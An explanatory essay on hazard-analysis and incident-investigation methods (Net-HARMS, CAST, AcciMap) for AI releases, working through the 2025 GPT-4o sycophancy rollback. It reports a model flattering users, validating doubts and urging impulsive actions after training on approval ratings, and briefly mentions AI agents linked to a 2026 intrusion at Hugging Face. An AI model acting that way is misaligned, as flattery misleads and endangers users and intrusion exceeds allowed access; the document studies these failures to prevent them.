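*Identifying risks and emergent risks across sociotechnical systems* (Dallat, Salmon and Goode, 2018) introduced Net-HARMS for outdoor education in Australia, where schools and activity centres assessed risk mainly by looking at the activity itself. *Injury in the Wild* (Dallat and Salmon, 2017) examined four of these assessments, which listed 77 hazards, including sharks, sunburn and falling trees. Almost none of the hazards concerned trip planning.

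Yet planning can matter a great deal. Dallat's *Beyond Likelihood and Consequence* diagrams the causes of a student's drowning in a dam at a school camp. Two of the causes were that the camp took place before the school's swimming assessments and that the staff did not know how well the students could swim. A scheduling decision that looked harmless had made supervision at the dam more dangerous.

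Net-HARMS analysts would call the danger at the dam an emergent risk, meaning a risk that arises in one task because of a risk in a connected task. This concept is narrower than that of an emergent property in systems theory, which belongs to the whole system.

### The procedure

1. Break the work into tasks with hierarchical task analysis, and include planning and review as well as the activity itself.
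2. Link the tasks in a network, as in EAST.
3. Take each task through a fixed list of risk modes, which are general ways for a task to go wrong. Write down every credible risk and its consequence.
4. Rate each risk's likelihood and severity as low, medium or high (this step is optional), and propose a control.
5. Take each credible risk along the links from its task. At each linked task, go through the list of modes again and ask whether the first risk could make that task go wrong in this way. Propose controls for these emergent risks too.

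Dallat and colleagues adapted the list of modes from SHERPA, a 1986 method for predicting human error, so that it would cover a whole organisation. Here are the modes, with what each could mean for T2, the evaluation of the candidate in the release example:

| Risk mode | What it could mean for T2 |
|---|---|
| Task mistimed | The team tests the candidate after users already have it |
| Task omitted | The team skips the tests because the update looks small |
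| Task done inadequately | The tests leave out users with dangerous plans |
| Inadequate tool or object | The test set has only single questions, so the team never sees a long conversation |
| Inappropriate task | The team measures how much people like the candidate instead of whether it is safe |
| Information not communicated | The release manager never gets the results |
| Wrong information communicated | The report gives an earlier candidate's scores |
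| Inadequate information communicated | The report says "pass" but not what the team tested |
| Communication mistimed | The results arrive after the release decision |
| Adverse conditions | The team works through the night to meet a deadline |

(The method has its own codes for the modes, including T1 to T5, which have nothing to do with the tasks of the same names in the release example.)

Dallat and Salmon give outdoor examples of all these modes except wrong and mistimed communication. Some are less obvious than a forgotten task. One example of adverse conditions is parents signing a consent form in a noisy room without taking in what they are agreeing to. A coordinator may also choose a route out of strong personal preference, which makes the task inappropriate even if they plan the route carefully.

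The "inappropriate task" mode is useful for AI because it covers work that people do well but should not do, such as training the assistant on thumbs-up ratings.

### From a weak evaluation to weak monitoring

Suppose the analyst judges two of the risks at T2 credible: the tests leave out dangerous plans, and the report doesn't explain what a pass covers. T2 has outgoing links to T1 and T3. The analyst follows the first risk along the link to T3, the release decision, and goes through the modes again.

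A weak evaluation could cause the manager to decide badly, because the results contain no warning about dangerous plans. The analyst records this as an emergent risk. A weak evaluation might also cause the manager to decide too early, since a short evaluation finishes sooner, but it probably wouldn't cause the manager to omit the decision.

The published procedure traces a risk in one task to the tasks linked to it. To reach T4, the analyst takes the emergent risk at T3 as a new starting point and repeats the step. A manager who has just approved a version as safe has less reason to look for harm afterwards, so a bad approval at T3 makes monitoring at T4 worse.

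| Task | Risk | Control |
|---|---|---|
| T2 Evaluate the candidate | The tests leave out dangerous plans | Add test conversations in which users describe such plans |
| T3 Decide on release | The manager approves a candidate that endorses dangerous plans | Allow approval only when every hazard has a test |
| T4 Monitor use | The manager trusts the pass and watches only ratings and the length of conversations | Have doctors review a sample of health conversations after every release, whatever the test results |

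All three risks have the same mode, "task done inadequately", but they need different controls. In his summary of the 2018 paper, Ben Hutchinson, a safety manager, quotes its explanation that emergent risks are additional to the first risk and different from it, so a control on the first may not be enough. The new tests at T2 could still miss some kind of dangerous plan, but the doctors' review might catch it, because the review doesn't depend on anyone having thought of the right test.

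STPA also identified the bad approval and the failure to notice harm, but as two separate scenarios. Net-HARMS connects them, which shows that the company's monitoring is likely to be weakest when its evaluation has failed. Multiplying the two failure rates as if they were independent, as in a simple fault tree, would therefore underestimate the company's risk.

### How the work grows

The number of prompts in the first pass is easy to work out:

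Tasks × modes = 5 × 10 = 50

In the second pass, the number for each task is:

Credible risks × outgoing links × modes

For T2 this gives 2 × 2 × 10 = 40 prompts. If every task in the example had two credible risks, the seven links would give:

2 × 7 × 10 = 140

So the two passes together need 190 prompts for a company with only five tasks. Continuing to a third task, as in the chain from T2 to T4, requires more. If each of the 14 combinations of a risk and a link produced one emergent risk, following all those risks one link further would take another 180 prompts.

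An analyst can dismiss many prompts in seconds, but with enough of them, a tired analyst will dismiss some that deserved more thought. The process also has no natural end. Every task in the release example lies on a loop, and the chain from T2 through T3, T4 and T1 returns to T2 after four links. The analyst needs a stopping rule, such as ending a chain when it returns to a task already in it, or when an existing control would reliably break it.

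The total also depends on how the analyst divides the work. Splitting each task in two doubles the first pass and usually more than doubles the number of links the analyst could draw.

### A rafting trip with 1,595 risks

Dallat and colleagues tried the method on a five-day school rafting and camping programme. They divided it into 54 tasks, from establishing the need for the trip to reconciling the budget afterwards. The task diagram puts 19 of these in the delivery of the trip and 35 in design, planning and review. With Dallat and Salmon's counts of the risks, this gives:

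| Stage | Tasks | Task risks | Emergent risks | Emergent risks per task risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design, planning and review | 35 | 141 | 1,131 | 8.0 |
| Delivery | 19 | 91 | 232 | 2.5 |
| Total | 54 | 232 | 1,363 | 5.9 |

(The two appearances of 232 seem to be a coincidence.)

One emergent risk starts with an incomplete programme outline. The rafting then starts at the wrong time and finishes in the dark, and wet students become hypothermic as the temperature drops. Another starts with poor resource planning. In bad weather, the buses have already gone, so there is no spare vehicle for an evacuation. A conventional assessment might well list hypothermia, but it would be less likely to trace it to the outline.

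Dallat and colleagues conclude that design, planning and review have the most potential for introducing risks into the system. The accident evidence makes this plausible, but the counts support it less strongly than they appear to. Planning has more task risks than delivery partly because the analysts listed more planning tasks. Delivery has slightly more risks per task, at 4.8 compared with 4.0 for planning. Early tasks can also affect more later tasks, so they will tend to produce more emergent risks in almost any project. The analysts also treated all of the rafting as a single task, "commence and complete activity". If they had divided it into launching, paddling, stopping and landing, the delivery figures would have been higher for the same level of danger.

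Some emergent risks are also nearly the same. In Dallat's example, someone works out staffing and resources too late, and the emergent risk is "insufficient resources for the rafting program" under one mode and "inadequate resources" for the same programme under another.

The researchers then compared their list with the factors that had contributed to injuries in 351 incident reports. According to Hutchinson, the list included all but four of 119 factors, or about 97 per cent. But it also included 1,476 risks, about 93 per cent of the predictions, that did not appear in the reports.

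A list of 1,595 risks has a good chance of including almost anything that happens on a rafting trip, so the first figure means little without the second. The researchers reply that an unmatched risk may not have caused an injury yet, and that the reports rarely mention decisions by managers or regulators. Both points are reasonable, and experts who examined the false alarms in a later test, Dallat, Salmon and Goode's *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, thought they might be credible risks. But a credible risk is not necessarily worth spending time on. The study shows that the method produces broad lists, but not that it helps a school identify the risks most likely to hurt someone.

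### Cyclists, automated vehicles and AI

Researchers have since used Net-HARMS outside school trips. Hulme, McLean and colleagues (2021), in *Systems thinking-based risk assessment methods applied to sports performance*, applied it, STPA and the broken-links method to elite women's road cycling, where the loss was poor team performance. All three methods produced useful results, but they differed in the number and types of risks they found.

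The closest application of Net-HARMS to AI is a small study of automated vehicles, which Read, Salmon and colleagues (2019) called an initial proof of concept. *Identifying the risks associated with automated vehicles across the system lifecycle* maps the vehicles' life cycle and identifies task risks, emergent risks and controls. Covering the life cycle makes sense for AI too, since a decision made during training may not hurt anyone until months after release.

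No one seems to have published a Net-HARMS analysis of a chat assistant or any other deployed AI model. Paul Salmon helped invent the method, but he and his colleagues used broken nodes and broken links instead when they studied the imagined AGI combat aircraft. More generally, *From Silos to Systems* (2024), which used STPA, described empirical work on system-level hazard analysis of AI as surprisingly minimal. The release example can show how Net-HARMS would work on an AI release, but nobody has reported whether a real AI team found it worth the effort.

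### Ratings without an operating record

The ratings of low, medium and high need a basis. *Neonatal nasogastric tube feeding in a low-resource African setting*, a SHERPA study of feeding newborn babies through a tube, defines them. Low probability means that nobody has known the error to happen, medium that it happens occasionally, and high that it happens frequently. Severity runs from no risk of injury, through minor injury, to serious injury or death. Three researchers agreed on the entries, and an expert who trains neonatal nurses reviewed them.

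This works tolerably well for tube feeding, which nurses have done many times and which changes slowly. It fails for an unreleased AI model. Nobody has known the new version to harm anyone, so every harm would get a low rating, which could easily be mistaken for evidence of safety. Experience with the previous version helps only as far as the two versions behave alike, and updates are usually meant to change how the assistant behaves.

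Scale causes a second difficulty. Suppose one health conversation in 100,000 leads to serious harm, and the assistant has 200,000 health conversations a day. An analyst considering a single conversation would call the probability of harm low, but across all the company's conversations, two people a day would be seriously harmed on average.

Emergent risks need an extra convention. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the tests miss a dangerous weakness and, if they do, a 90 per cent chance that the manager approves the candidate. An analyst who takes the weak tests as given would rate the bad approval as highly likely. An analyst who asks how often the whole chain will occur would get:

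0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18

Both are sensible answers to different questions, so a team has to agree which one it is rating.

Severity is also hard to rate, because the same encouraging reply may have no effect on one user and lead to another's death. If the analyst assumes the worst case every time, they will rate nearly every row "high", and the column will no longer help anyone set priorities.

Incident collections can fill part of the gap. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) recommends them as a source of ideas about which hazards to consider. They are less useful for estimating likelihoods, because they contain reported cases but not the number of conversations in which nothing went wrong. Until a company has figures from its own tests and monitoring, the table would be more accurate with a fourth rating, "no record", so that readers don't mistake missing data for a "low" likelihood.

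### Where an analysis goes wrong

The easiest mistake to make with Net-HARMS is to stop after the first pass, because the list already looks complete and the second pass is slower and harder. A team that stops there has done something close to an ordinary SHERPA analysis with a wider set of tasks. In the rafting study, stopping there would have missed 85 per cent of the risks on the final list, including the risk of the students finishing in the dark.

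Finishing both passes can produce more risks than a school has time to assess. If a school spent ten minutes on each of the 1,595 rafting risks, it would need about 266 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, for one five-day trip. Dallat and Salmon wanted a method quick and cheap enough for teachers to use. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* calls listing every possible harm from an AI system intractable, and proposes looking for bottlenecks instead.

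Grouping risks by consequence makes a long list more manageable. Dallat and Salmon list six ways crisis planning can go wrong, such as planning too late or using an untested template. Four lead to an ineffective plan, and the other two leave some staff unaware of it. A school could address most of these risks by testing its plan in a drill and briefing everyone who would use it. In the release example, the rule that every hazard must have a test would similarly address several rows at once.

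Some emergent risks only repeat the original risk in different words. For example, "the release decision relies on a weak evaluation" adds little to "the evaluation is weak". A reviewer can ask what the person doing the second task would do differently because of the first risk. For the release decision, the entry should record that the manager approves a dangerous candidate.

Missing tasks are harder to spot because no prompt is ever applied to them. The release example has no task for setting goals and deadlines, although the company's leadership does both. The deadline can therefore appear only as an adverse condition in somebody else's work, so the analysis would suggest ways to cope with it but would not prompt anyone to ask whether the leadership should have set it. An analyst can catch this kind of omission by checking that every actor has at least one task.

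A person working alone will also miss things that colleagues in other jobs would notice. Dallat's thesis, *More than People, Equipment and Environment* (2018), found that using several analysts was central to identifying the most credible risks. The group analysing an AI release should include someone from training, someone from evaluation and someone who reads the complaints, because a link between two tasks may be obvious only to the person whose task is affected.

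## Investigating an AI incident with CAST and AcciMap

Investigators use Leveson's CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) and Rasmussen's AcciMap to explain why nobody prevented an accident. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that ran ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too easily. The incident is a good case for both methods because OpenAI published two accounts of it. The release example is a simplified version of this kind of event, so finding the danger there doesn't show that the methods used there would have predicted the real one.

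### The five steps of CAST

Joel Parker Henderson, a software developer, summarises Leveson's *CAST Handbook* in *Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST)*, on Ecosyste.ms. The steps are:

1. Assemble the facts. Define the system, the loss, the hazard and the safety constraint. List the events without drawing conclusions or blaming anyone, and list the safeguards that existed.
2. Draw the control structure (who directed what, and with what feedback) that was meant to prevent this hazard.
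3. For each part of the structure, establish what it contributed to the loss, and why people thought at the time that they were doing the right thing.
4. Look for causes that cut across the structure, such as poor communication, economic pressure, safety culture and changes over time.
5. Write recommendations, assign each one to somebody, and set up feedback to find out whether it worked.

Investigators also write down the questions they can't yet answer. Leveson did this in *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident*, about an explosion at a Dutch chemical plant in June 2014. She worked from the official report and could not obtain much of the information she needed, so she included questions that the original investigators could have asked.

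Investigators can save time by reusing the control structure and unsafe control actions from an earlier STPA of the same system, as *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) points out. They can also learn why the STPA didn't prevent the accident. Perhaps the analysts missed the scenario, or they found it but nobody put an effective control in place, or the system changed afterwards.

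### Assembling the facts

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) supplies most of the timeline:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Before 24 April | OpenAI combines several training changes in one candidate. Most test results look good, but some expert testers feel that the model's behaviour is slightly off. |
| 24–25 April | OpenAI releases the update. |
| 26–27 April | Staff monitor early use. By Sunday the 27th they can see that the model is not behaving as intended. |
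| Late on 27 April | OpenAI changes the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) to reduce the harm quickly. |
| 28 April | OpenAI starts restoring the previous version, which takes about 24 hours. |
| 2 May | OpenAI publishes its longer explanation. |

Some users may therefore have had the update for about five days, although the new system prompt softened its behaviour for the last two. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the earlier, shorter account, puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million. OpenAI does not report how many of them used the update.

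The hazard is similar to the one in the release example. According to OpenAI, the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The constraint might be that ChatGPT must not reinforce dangerous beliefs or plans in order to please the user.

The loss is harder to establish. OpenAI acknowledges risks to mental health but does not report an injury. In CAST, an incident is an event that could have caused a loss but didn't, and the two posts document only an incident. Georgetown Law's July 2025 *Tech Brief* responded to a *New York Times* article about people who spiralled after talking to a chatbot. An investigator would have to check which version they were using, and when, before counting any of their experiences as a loss from this update.

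OpenAI used four safeguards before the release. Staff ran the candidate on fixed sets of questions, which OpenAI calls offline evaluations. Experts talked to it and judged how it felt to use. Safety tests checked for serious harms. A small number of users also tried the candidate in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions.

### Why each decision seemed right

OpenAI writes "we" throughout, so the division of roles below is an inference from how it describes its process. The actions and reasons are the ones OpenAI reports.

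| Role | Action | Reason it seemed right | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training staff | Added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, along with changes to memory and fresher data | Each change had looked beneficial on its own, and a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong | Did anyone check how the changes together affected the main training signal? |
| Evaluation staff | Ran release tests, none of which specifically tracked sycophancy | The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users | Had anyone proposed a sycophancy test? |
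| Expert testers | Reported that the behaviour felt slightly off | Some were more concerned about tone and style | What did they write, and who read it? |
| Whoever approved the launch | Released the update | Most results were good, users in the A/B test liked it, and the doubts were subjective | Who decided, and was there a deadline? |

The first row is the least intuitive because it involves several good changes adding up to a bad one. OpenAI trains the model on several signals at once and believes the changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

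Made-up numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a frank reply scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.4 on users' approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. The total score is a weighted average:

| Weight on the main signal | Weight on approval | Frank reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| 70% | 30% | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.70 | 0.72 |

If two changes each take ten points from the main signal's weight, the frank reply still scores higher after either change alone, but both changes together make training favour the flattering reply. OpenAI has not published its real weights, and it describes this explanation as an early assessment.

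The person who approved the launch had a process model (a set of beliefs about the candidate) based on good test results and satisfied users. OpenAI also expected the update to be fairly subtle, and it had not made deeply personal advice a primary focus. The decision was understandable but still not a good one, since OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time and the company's guidelines for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy.

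### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency to believe, once we know an outcome, that people could have predicted it. Ecosyste.ms lists "should have", "could have" and "if only" as warning signs. OpenAI uses the first in its account, writing of its testers' doubts that "we should've paid closer attention".

That may be true, but it doesn't help anyone recognise the next important doubt. Leveson advises investigators to ask why an action made sense to the person who took it. An investigator can do this by collecting only what the decision-makers had in front of them on 23 April. The testers' comment then appears as one vague remark beside a large set of good results.

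How much it was worth depends on how often testers had said similar things about updates that turned out fine. Suppose that one update in ten is bad, and that testers feel uneasy about 80 per cent of the bad ones and 30 per cent of the good ones. (These figures are also invented.) The probability that an update is bad, given that testers feel uneasy, is:

(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3) ≈ 0.23

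On these numbers, the managers would be right to think the update was probably fine. They would also have good reason to delay it, because a 23 per cent chance of releasing a bad version to millions of people justifies a few more days of testing. An investigator who considers only what people knew at the time can therefore still criticise a decision. This criticism is also more useful than criticism based on hindsight, because it leads to a rule that people could have followed at the time, such as "investigate any unease before launch".

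This method can't remove the bias entirely. Hollnagel and Macleod (2019), in *The imperfections of accident analysis*, argue that finding an accident's cause is a psychological process rather than a logical one, and is never completely free of bias. The only public description of the testers' doubts here comes from a company that already knew the doubts were justified. Notes written before the launch would be better evidence.

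*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about tools for investigators. For a chat model, the most useful records would be the weights on the training signals, the full test results, the testers' comments and the minutes of the launch decision, none of which are included in OpenAI's two posts.

### Causes that cut across the structure

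The most important shared weakness is that training and testing relied on the same kind of evidence. The new training signal came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B test also measured such ratings, along with users' preferences and patterns of use. If the model learned to win approval by agreeing with people, the A/B test would tend to show an improvement. OpenAI reports both uses of the ratings but doesn't draw this connection, so it is an inference. If it is right, the two safeguards shared a weakness, as the spoilers and reversers did at Warsaw.

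Knowledge inside the company also did not reach the people who needed it. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance and on mirroring, in which a model reflects a user's attitudes back at them, but this work was not yet part of the release process.

Meanwhile, OpenAI writes that it was seeing more people ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier. A test programme that was adequate for one set of uses can become inadequate when those uses change. Since May 2024 the company had also released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness. An investigator might ask whether such launches had come to feel routine, but no public evidence shows that they had.

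OpenAI does not discuss the other causes that CAST covers, such as commercial pressure. A fair report would leave open whether competition hurried the launch.

### Beyond "a test was missing"

An inquiry that stopped at the missing sycophancy test would recommend adding one, as OpenAI began doing after the rollback. That is sensible, but the test might not have stopped this launch. At the time, OpenAI used its evaluations of hallucination and deception more to track overall progress than to block releases. It could easily have treated a sycophancy score the same way, and a manager could have launched despite a poor result.

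A CAST investigation would lead to a longer list:

| Finding | Recommendation | OpenAI's announced response |
|---|---|---|
| No release test tracked sycophancy | Add one | Yes |
| Behaviour problems did not formally block a launch | Let them block it, even on testers' judgement alone | Yes |
| Training and the A/B test both relied on users' approval | Add a measure of harm that does not depend on approval | Partly: better A/B tests, and more weight on long-term satisfaction |
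| Research on emotional reliance had not reached the release process | Make somebody responsible for turning research into release tests | Partly: new sycophancy tests, but no named role |
| Changes that looked good separately combined badly | Check the main training signal whenever changes are combined | None |

Besides addressing the missing test, OpenAI promised to try some updates on volunteers first and to announce even small updates with their known limitations. The third row deserves the most attention. Long-term satisfaction is probably a better guide than an immediate thumbs-up, but a person can stay satisfied for months with an assistant that supports a bad decision. Reviews by doctors, as in the release example, would not have this weakness.

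OpenAI's posts also don't name a person responsible for each recommendation or describe a way to check whether it worked, both of which CAST requires once the recommendations are written.

Leveson compares fixing one cause at a time to playing whack-a-mole. If OpenAI had added only a sycophancy test, another bad trait that nobody measured could have reached the public in the same way.

*M-CARE* (2026), which describes AI misbehaviour in the form of medical case reports, includes this update. It attributes the behaviour to a badly calibrated feedback loop in training that gave too much weight to users' immediate satisfaction. This explanation is useful to an engineer repairing the model, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI released the update. It is also more definite than OpenAI's second account, in which the company wrote only that each change "may have played a part".

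### Drawing an AcciMap

In an AcciMap, the analyst arranges an accident's causes by how far removed they were from the outcome, and draws arrows to show how they interacted. Branford, Hopkins and Naikar (2009) wrote a standard guide, *Guidelines for ACCIMAP Analysis*. The levels follow Rasmussen's, from government down to the work itself, but analysts adapt them. Patient Safety Learning's *AcciMap* has six levels, with outcomes at the bottom. A hospital version in the same organization's *Application of SEIPS and AcciMap to a patient safety incident* has five, and the top one includes media influence and public expectations as well as government targets.

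The analyst starts with the outcome, writes each cause in a box at the appropriate level, and draws an arrow from each cause to its effect. To test an arrow, the analyst asks whether the effect would probably have happened without the cause. Here are the boxes for the GPT-4o update:

| Level | Boxes |
|---|---|
| Government | No public evidence |
| Regulators and associations | No public evidence |
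| Company management | **A** Behaviour problems did not formally block launches; **B** Personal advice was not a primary focus |
| Technical and operational management | **C** No release test tracked sycophancy; **D** The A/B test measured approval; **E** Staff combined several training changes |
| Events and people's actions | **F** The main training signal lost influence; **G** Testers' doubts did not name sycophancy; **H** OpenAI launched the update |
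| Outcome | **I** Users received an assistant that agreed with them too easily |

The arrows for the model and its release are E→F, F→I and H→I. The arrows for the launch decision are A→H, C→H, D→H and G→H, and the arrow for the missing test is B→C.

Reading the map upwards from I shows that the outcome required both a sycophantic model and a decision to release it. A technical explanation covers only E, F and I.

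The arrows need more evidence than the boxes. OpenAI reports both B and C, for instance, but doesn't claim that B led to C, so a careful analyst would draw B→C as a dotted line. F is OpenAI's own belief, and E→F depends on it. The two empty levels mean only that the public evidence ends there. An investigator could ask whether any regulator had the power to require a behaviour test before launch, and whether anyone had considered using that power.

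HPOG's *Introduction to AcciMap* places factors such as technical failures, misunderstandings and fatigue at the lower levels. Writing "loss of situational awareness" in a box names a problem without explaining it. CAST makes this harder because the analyst must record what each person believed and why. An AcciMap is easier to take in because the whole explanation fits on one page.

The two methods also treat development differently. According to Leveson, Rasmussen's model covers only a system's operation and treats engineering as an outside input, whereas STAMP has one control structure for development and another for operation. This matters for AI because much of the trouble in April 2025 arose in training. The AcciMap above includes training only because the analyst chose to add it.

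### Published investigations of AI incidents

There seems to be no published CAST or AcciMap of an AI incident from 2025 or 2026. The best worked example, *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems* (Walsh and Schulker, 2025), analyses an older case in which a health system used a model's risk scores to choose patients for extra care. Patients above the 97th percentile entered the programme automatically, and those above the 55th went to a doctor for evaluation. Black patients in the programme were significantly sicker than white patients with the same score, which suggested that other Black patients who needed care were not getting it.

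The developers had trained the model to predict future costs from insurance claims, as a stand-in for medical need. Some groups use essential services less than they need to, so their claims are low and the model underestimated how ill they were. Walsh and Schulker then asked why nobody had corrected this:

- the engineers had limited knowledge of the medical and social context, and no better measure of need was available;
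- the administrators approved a model whose workings they could not see;
- the doctors trusted the model, and showed a similar bias when they assigned patients themselves;
- none of them had feedback on how well the model worked in use.

Giving doctors the final decision would therefore work only if they did not share the model's bias. As in the GPT-4o case, a convenient measure had replaced what people cared about. Walsh and Schulker recommended predicting something closer to need, such as the number of active chronic conditions, and publishing anonymised results so people could see trends between groups. They also suggested involving medical experts in the design and trying other ways to divide the work between the model and clinicians.

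They also examined 100 incidents from a public database and found that the same 7 losses and 14 hazards kept recurring. None of these was specific to AI, although they expected that the unsafe actions and remedies might be.

CAST tends to produce many recommendations. MIT's partnership for systems approaches to safety (PSAS) lists a 2024 case about laboratory data in a clinic. The analysts, who included Leveson, made dozens of recommendations beyond the changes that followed the first investigation. This shows that CAST goes further than an ordinary inquiry, but not that the extra recommendations prevented anything.

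The closest thing to a systemic investigation from 2026 is *Deviant Machines*, an organisational analysis of incidents during AI evaluations. One was the July intrusion at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The company's security software detected signs of an attack but rated the alert too low to trigger a call to the staff on duty. When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, it did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July. An investigation confined to either company would have missed some of the feedback failures.

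The misconfigured evaluations that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 raise the same difficulty, because responsibility was divided between organisations. An investigator would have to draw one control structure that covers all of them and ask who was supposed to check the configuration.

### Who is accountable?

If every decision made sense to the person who made it, and every cause has another cause behind it, it can seem that nobody is responsible. Companies have a reason to like this conclusion, because "the system failed" is a more comfortable finding than "the vice-president ignored a warning".

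Leveson replies that blame is "a matter for courts", while engineers and managers need to know why something happened. Punishing a person doesn't change the conditions that led to the mistake, and the threat of punishment encourages people to hide information. She still wants people to be accountable, and in STAMP the analyst assigns responsibility, authority and accountability when designing the control structure. A CAST report therefore states what each controller was supposed to do and what they did instead, but leaves any punishment to others.

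This is a good answer where courts or regulators conduct their own inquiries. It is weaker where the only account is the company's blame-free one, as is largely the case for the GPT-4o update. Ecosyste.ms advises that investigators be independent of the managers in charge of the area where the events occurred, and report to someone above them. OpenAI doesn't say who investigated the update.

*AUDITA* (2026) proposes certified records of what AI agents do, which could support both a blame-free CAST analysis and a separate account of who was liable and for how much. Sharing the records would stop a company from using the CAST analysis to avoid the liability inquiry. Leveson's worry about secrecy would remain, because logs don't record what people were thinking, and staff may speak less freely if their interviews could end up in court.

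A blame-free report can leave out people's names, but it must include their roles. OpenAI has promised to give testers' judgement more weight in future launches. Because it wrote only that "we decided to launch", outsiders can't tell whose decision the testers would have to change, or whether anyone who shares their doubts has the authority to stop a release.

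## Fitting the analyses into AI development

Some of OpenAI's testers had doubts about the GPT-4o update before its launch, but the company's process did not require anyone to act on those doubts. A hazard analysis can also go unused if a company finishes it after the decision it was meant to inform, or sends it to someone without the authority to act on it. Analysts therefore need to know which decision each analysis is for, who will make that decision, and which later changes will make the analysis outdated.

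### From data collection to withdrawal

Here is one possible schedule for the release example:

| Stage and decision | Who takes part | Inputs | Output | Redo when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Data collection:** which material to use | Training team, a lawyer, someone who knows the users | Sources, filters, list of losses | Hazards, and limits on the data | A source or filter changes |
| **Training:** which behaviour to reward | Training and evaluation teams, doctors | Hazards, proposed signals, past complaints | Unwanted behaviour to test for | A signal or its weight changes |
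| **Evaluation:** whether the tests cover the hazards | Evaluation team, doctors, someone who reads complaints | Hazards, loss scenarios, test set | New tests, and a list of untested hazards | The model, its tools or its users change |
| **Release:** approve, limit or refuse | Release manager, evaluation team, leadership | Test results, untested hazards, rollback plan | A signed decision with conditions | The candidate or a safeguard changes after the tests |
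| **Monitoring:** keep, correct or withdraw | Release manager, evaluation team, doctors | Sampled conversations, complaints, recorded assumptions | Warnings and new scenarios | People use the assistant differently, or somebody reports a near miss |
| **Withdrawal:** which version to restore, and how | Release manager, training and evaluation teams | Known faults of both versions | A rollback plan, and a way to confirm that it worked | The tools or users have changed since the older version |

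The company should plan the withdrawal before the release, since nobody will have time for a careful analysis while users are at risk. The older version may no longer be safe either. If the company has since connected the assistant to a pharmacy so that it can manage prescriptions, a rollback would give this tool to a model that has never been tested with it and might use it badly.

Some changes affect much more of the analysis than others:

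| Change | Example | What to redo |
|---|---|---|
| New model | The company trains the next version | All the tests, and every scenario that depends on how the model behaves |
| New tools | The assistant can cancel a prescription | Everything, starting with the losses |
| New users | The company opens the assistant to teenagers | Losses, hazards, test conversations and the way users complain |
| Altered safeguard | Staff delete an instruction to suggest seeing a doctor | Every scenario that relied on the safeguard, and the related tests |

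Giving the assistant new tools requires the most analysis because it can then cause harm directly. An assistant that can only give advice might tell a user to stop taking a medicine, but the user still has to decide whether to do so. If the assistant can cancel the prescription, the analyst has to treat it as a controller with its own control actions.

A change to a safeguard is the easiest to overlook, because it may be one deleted line in the system prompt. If the analysts have listed the scenarios that depend on each safeguard, whoever deletes the line can look up which scenarios it affects.

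### Dobbe's argument for system safety

Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, argued in 2022 that people who build and govern AI should learn from system safety, the field that Leveson helped to create. He reasoned that no design choice about a model can make an AI system safe by itself, because harm also depends on where people use the system, whom it affects, and which formal and informal rules surround it. A hazard analysis therefore has to include all of these. Engineers in other industries had reached this conclusion after decades of accidents involving software, and Dobbe thought AI developers did not need to go through the same accidents to learn it.

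*From Silos to Systems*, which Dobbe wrote with Shalaleh Rismani and AJung Moon, gives the example of an algorithm that warns doctors when a premature baby may be developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. An audit of the algorithm alone could find its accuracy acceptable, but it would not cover whether a doctor trusts a wrong warning or misunderstands a correct one, and either mistake could lead to a baby's death.

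The article acknowledges that the comparison with older industries has limits. People agree that an aircraft should not crash but disagree about which effects of an AI system count as harm. AI systems also differ in how easy they are to inspect, so the same step of an analysis may be routine for a simple statistical model and very difficult for an image generator.

Dobbe's argument gives developers a reason to try these methods. Rismani has led most of the research on whether developers can use them in an ordinary AI company.

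### What practitioners thought in 2022

*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 30 people who assessed the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies. Eleven were researchers, nine were analysts or advisers, eight were managers and two were engineers. The interviews took place between June and August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT launched.

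The practitioners first described how they worked. Four of the six companies had formal ethics reviews, but there was no agreed definition of risk. One product manager said that sociologists thought in terms of harm and engineers in terms of failure. Several problems would make any hazard analysis difficult:

- Companies rewarded product teams for launching things, so a review that delayed a launch counted against them.
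- Some reviews were optional.
- It was often unclear who had to check a component, such as a dataset that several teams used.
- People who found a risk might have no power to do anything about it.
- After a launch, companies had no rigorous way to find harm unless users, journalists or outside auditors reported it.

The interviewer then explained FMEA using the example of a car tyre, and STPA using the example of a new surgical technique. Each explanation took about five minutes, and about ten minutes of discussion followed. The practitioners liked the structure of both methods. They thought STPA was better at showing how a model fits into a larger decision, and they liked that it starts with the people who might lose something. But they doubted that control and feedback could represent every social relationship, and they wondered how either method would work for a general-purpose model with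 no fixed use.

They also doubted that their companies would adopt the methods. One product manager described the methods as "so far from where our engineering culture is at" that a company might need to hire a new kind of employee. Others wanted concrete evidence that STPA worked before investing in it.

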